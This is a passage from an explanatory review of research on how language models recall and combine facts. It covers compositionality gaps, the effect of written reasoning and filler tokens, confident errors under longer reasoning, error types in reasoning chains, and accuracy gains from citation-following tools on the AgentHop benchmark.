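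Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model depends on its written steps, because the model can reread the edited name. That concern applies when testing whether the model followed its own reasoning in the original run. But rereading is also how a written bridge helps, so the text edit is a fair test of whether the model can use one. The patch may understate the dependence, since later tokens can still attend to the original name in the layers below the patched one.

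Nonsense names also make the written steps more important than they would be in ordinary use. The model has no stored associations between invented words, so it has few other ways to reach the answer, but it might have a stored association between "Superstition" and Lula. Repeating the experiment with real entities and no facts in the prompt would show how often a model still gives the right answer after someone changes the singer's name in its reasoning.

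## Reasoning-trained models on questions that need many facts

A reasoning-trained model writes out its steps without being asked. If it still makes a mistake on a question that needs several facts, it may have failed to recall a fact or to combine the facts it recalled. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reasoning helps with both, and that the strongest models are now limited more by recall than by combining facts when the facts are obscure and the question takes few steps.

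### How much of the gap reasoning closes

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared reasoning-trained models with models of the same generation without this training. The reasoning-trained models had smaller compositionality gaps, with 18% for o4-mini (2025) versus 49% for GPT-4o (2024), and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 (2025) versus 41% for DeepSeek V3 (2024). The researchers limited the reasoning to 2,000 tokens, so some of the remaining gap may come from attempts that reached the limit.

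Yu and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in one model, Qwen3-8B (2025), so differences between models can't explain their results. Their questions require the model to date several historical events, then rank them or pick the ones that fall after a given event or within an interval. They counted only questions where the model reliably knew every date. With reasoning off, the model got 57% of questions wrong when they involved about four events and 92% when they involved about eight. With up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, those error rates fell to 29% and 23%.

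The samples are small, with 32 failures in all, of which reasoning repaired 23. Even with reasoning "off", the prompt asked for one to four sentences of it, so the experiment didn't test direct answering. It shows that a few sentences are too little for sorting many dates, which is unsurprising. With long reasoning, the model got only 4% of ranking questions wrong but still failed 53% of the questions about what came after a given event. Yu and colleagues also reviewed 251 failures from all their models and attributed 28% to format or marking, so the true failure rates are somewhat lower.

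Learning to write out reasoning is not enough to make a model good at questions that need many facts. One experiment compared three ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) on the same questions about two and four events. Before this training, the model got 70% of the four-event questions wrong. A copy trained to imitate written reasoning got 77% wrong, one trained to imitate only the answers got 64% wrong, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers, got 25% wrong. The gains from reinforcement learning didn't carry over well to questions about more events. After a longer run on questions with up to six events, the model still got 72% of the eight-event questions wrong. When the training included eight-event questions, this fell to 36%.

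### Facts that a model stores but can't produce

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the point where the answer appears and having it complete the sentence or answer a question, without reasoning. They checked whether it could recall the fact by removing the article and asking four questions, two in each direction ("Where did Oasis first play?" and "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?"). The model had to get all four right in more than half of eight attempts.

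The strongest models, including GPT-5 (August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), had stored 95–98% of the facts. They couldn't recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a reasoning-trained model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts it showed no sign of having stored. Reasoning therefore seems mostly to help a model recall facts it has already stored, and only occasionally to help it work out or guess new ones.

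It helped most where direct recall was weakest:

| Share of stored facts recalled | Without reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, facts from popular pages | 84.6% | 11.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, facts from rarely read pages | 63.3% | 20.1 points |
| GPT-5, questions in the article's direction | 82.9% | 12 points |
| GPT-5, questions in the reverse direction | 74% | 19 points |

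Questions that combine facts often need an obscure fact or a reversed one, so these gains matter for them too. The 11–12% figure overstates how often a single lookup fails, because a model must answer correctly in both directions to pass. But developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so a model will have stored far fewer facts from less prominent texts.

These figures come from Calderon and colleagues at Google Research, who tested Google's own models alongside OpenAI's. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the questions and marked the answers. GPT-5's marks matched Gemini's 98.2% of the time, so bias in the marking is unlikely to explain the results.

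### Why writing might help with a single fact

A question such as "Who is the 10th King of Nepal?" has no bridge entity to write down, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, another study led from Google Research, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B (all 2025) on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. They drew up to 100 answers per question and measured the chance that at least one of the first k was right. Reasoning raised this chance for every model, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The advantage often widened as k grew, whereas it should have shrunk if reasoning only made likely answers likelier.

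About a tenth of the questions in the SimpleQA-Verified set require several steps. Reasoning helped no more with these than with the rest, though there were too few for a firm comparison. This is further evidence that reasoning helps mostly by improving recall, not by splitting up the question.

Reasoning may help by giving the model extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with filler tokens, repeating the phrase "Let me think." until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose, and it rose by less when the phrase appeared only once. The benefit on SimpleQA-Verified grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined. In one case, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, but it gave the correct year, 2018, when the repeated phrase replaced its reasoning.

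Related facts can also act as cues. The researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest as context, with reasoning switched off. It did much better with these facts than with meaningless text of the same length. Without reasoning, it answered the Nepal question with "Jitari Malla", but when given the list of earlier kings, it correctly answered "Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev".

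Third, writing may let a model check several candidate answers. Gemini's reasoning often listed possible answers. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to produce the answers to reversed questions, but recognised them in multiple-choice tests as easily as the answers to ordinary questions. A model that can't produce an answer directly might therefore recognise it after writing down a few candidates. Neither study tested this mechanism separately, so it is the least certain of the three.

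Gekhman and colleagues credit the cues with most of the gain. That may be true when the model gets many attempts, but their figures for a single attempt suggest that extra computation accounts for more:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on one attempt | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Its own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
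| Its own reasoning, counting only attempts with no false facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

The last two rows leave out a few of the questions, so they aren't exactly comparable with the others. The meaningless phrase achieved most of what real reasoning did. But real reasoning may improve with training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* found that four reasoning-trained models didn't reason as well as they could on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning could improve their reasoning.

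### When the cues are false

The facts a model writes to cue its own recall can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use web search to check every fact in its own earlier reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts where all the facts were correct and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

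Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so attempts with false facts would succeed less often even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question. They fitted a line to the two success rates, where a slope of 1 would mean that false facts made no difference, and got slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. False facts do reduce success, but by much less than the raw percentages suggest. The harm could be larger in a composed question, because a false bridge entity also misdirects the next lookup.

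### Longer reasoning and confident errors

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether longer reasoning helps more, using 14 reasoning-trained models from 2025 without search or documents. They varied how long each model reasoned about two sets of factual questions and a set of multi-hop questions called FRAMES. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

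Longer reasoning hardly changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini's reasoning became more than eight times longer, but its scores on all three sets barely changed. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gained 3–5 percentage points when its reasoning effort went from low to medium, but nothing more at high effort, although it wrote more than twice as much. The Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA, from which SimpleQA-Verified derives, as their token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, and then levelled off. Part of that gain came from having enough tokens to finish their reasoning.

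This is consistent with the studies of recall, which compared reasoning with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues agree that turning reasoning on can help, but the gains level off as the reasoning gets longer.

Longer reasoning often led to more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, it raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The extra reasoning mainly changed how willing the models were to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors, but 93.1% of the improvement came from answering "I don't know".

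In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, had honoured a certain person. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it proposed "maybe in 2005", referred to the person's CV and a list of fellows on the society's website, neither of which it could see, and ended up fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers appear relatively earlier in longer reasoning, 17% of the way through on SimpleQA instead of 46%. Because that reasoning was over eight times as long, the wrong answer still appeared after more text, but the model also had far more text left in which to repeat and defend it.

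They also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose a question asks for an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could work out from general patterns. If A is the right answer, M the trained model and Y whatever the model writes, then

I(A; Y) ≤ I(A; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning only processes what the model already holds, so it can't add information about the birthday. But this doesn't explain why accuracy stalls on facts that the model has stored but can't recall, and Calderon and colleagues found plenty of those.

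Overconfidence may get worse when a question requires linking more facts. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on multi-hop science questions. On questions they got wrong without documents, most of the models became more overconfident as the number of hops increased.

### Where written chains go wrong

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by comparing the hops in a model's reasoning with the hops the question needs. One sample question, "Why did the founder of Versus die?", requires knowing that Gianni Versace founded the fashion line Versus and that he was shot. The table shows how a model might get this question wrong, next to a real case described earlier.

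| Error | What it would look like here | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hop | The model answers "Gianni Versace" | Qwen2.5-7B's "Latvia" when asked for a language |
| Wrong bridge | It takes Donatella Versace for the founder | Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong cover artist for *The Savage Frontier* |
| Needless hop | It also works out who owns the brand today | gpt-oss-20b's imagined CV and website |
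| Right chain, wrong fact | It says Gianni Versace died in a car crash | GPT-5.1's wrong area for Lahore |

(Qwen answered directly. The other three models wrote out steps.)

Yadav and colleagues annotated by hand 1,080 answers from DeepSeek-R1, four smaller models trained on its output, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (all 2025). Each question came with documents containing the facts, so the study tested how well models follow a chain of facts, not how well they recall them. Needless hops were the most common error across models and datasets, and they did more harm before the end of the chain than after it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made early needless hops on 73% of four-hop questions, and Claude did on 45%. These percentages match 8 and 5 questions out of 11, which suggests a small sample.

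The paper calls overthinking, meaning repetition and irrelevant detail, a systematic cause of wrong answers. The evidence shows only that overthinking and wrong answers occur together, and a hard question could cause both. DeepSeek-R1 also answered most of the MuSiQue questions correctly despite often straying from the ideal chain, so straying evidently did little harm to its accuracy.

When a model is given documents, most of its remaining errors are bound to be failures to select and combine facts. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* attributes 175 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 185 errors to composition failure, in which the model had the evidence in its context but didn't use it properly. Search had already reduced the number of errors, so this high share can't show that combining facts is harder for the model than recalling them.

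### Looking the facts up

*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared answering from memory with answering by search, on facts that few models are likely to have stored in detail. Its 1,011 multiple-choice questions are about computer science papers published between 2022 and 2025. A model starts from one paper and has to follow citations to the one or two papers that contain the answer, which may be two citations away. It can search, list references and read sections, with a limit of 20 turns and 200,000 tokens and a budget for tool use. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers are at Korean universities, and none of the scores came from the models' developers.

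They tested 19 models with tools and without, and examined three in detail:

| Accuracy on AgentHop | From memory | With tools, but no keyword search | With all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat (V3.2, 2025) | 18.3% | 53.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 31.7% | 54.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.3 codex (2026) | 48.6% | 79.3% | 82.5% |

Tools raised scores by 33 to 38 percentage points. Most of that gain came from following references and reading, and keyword search added little. When answering from memory, DeepSeek did worse than random guessing, probably because the wrong options were designed to be plausible. GPT-5.3 codex's score of 48.6% is what a model would get by knowing about 31% of the answers and guessing the rest.

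AgentHop also measures finding the evidence separately from using it. For questions that need two papers, it reports how often a model opened both and how often the model then answered correctly.

| With all tools | Opened both papers | Right after opening both | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 75.2% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3 codex (2026) | 62.3% | 90.2% | 82.5% |
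| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 64.3% | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 77.7% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 60.0% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (2026) | 55.3% | 46.5% | 41.3% |

The first five models failed to open both papers more often than they failed to use them, so finding the facts was their bigger problem. MiniMax-M2.7 had trouble with both finding and using the facts. When a question needed only one paper, it answered correctly 63.6% of the time after opening it. Its drop to 46.5% with two papers suggests that it had difficulty combining them.

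The success rates after reading probably overstate the models' ability, because models may find both papers more often for easier questions, and some of the right answers will be guesses. Gemini 3 Pro's scores imply that it was right on about 57% of the questions for which it hadn't opened every required paper. It could have relied on an abstract, read one of the two papers, remembered something relevant, or ruled out some of the four options.
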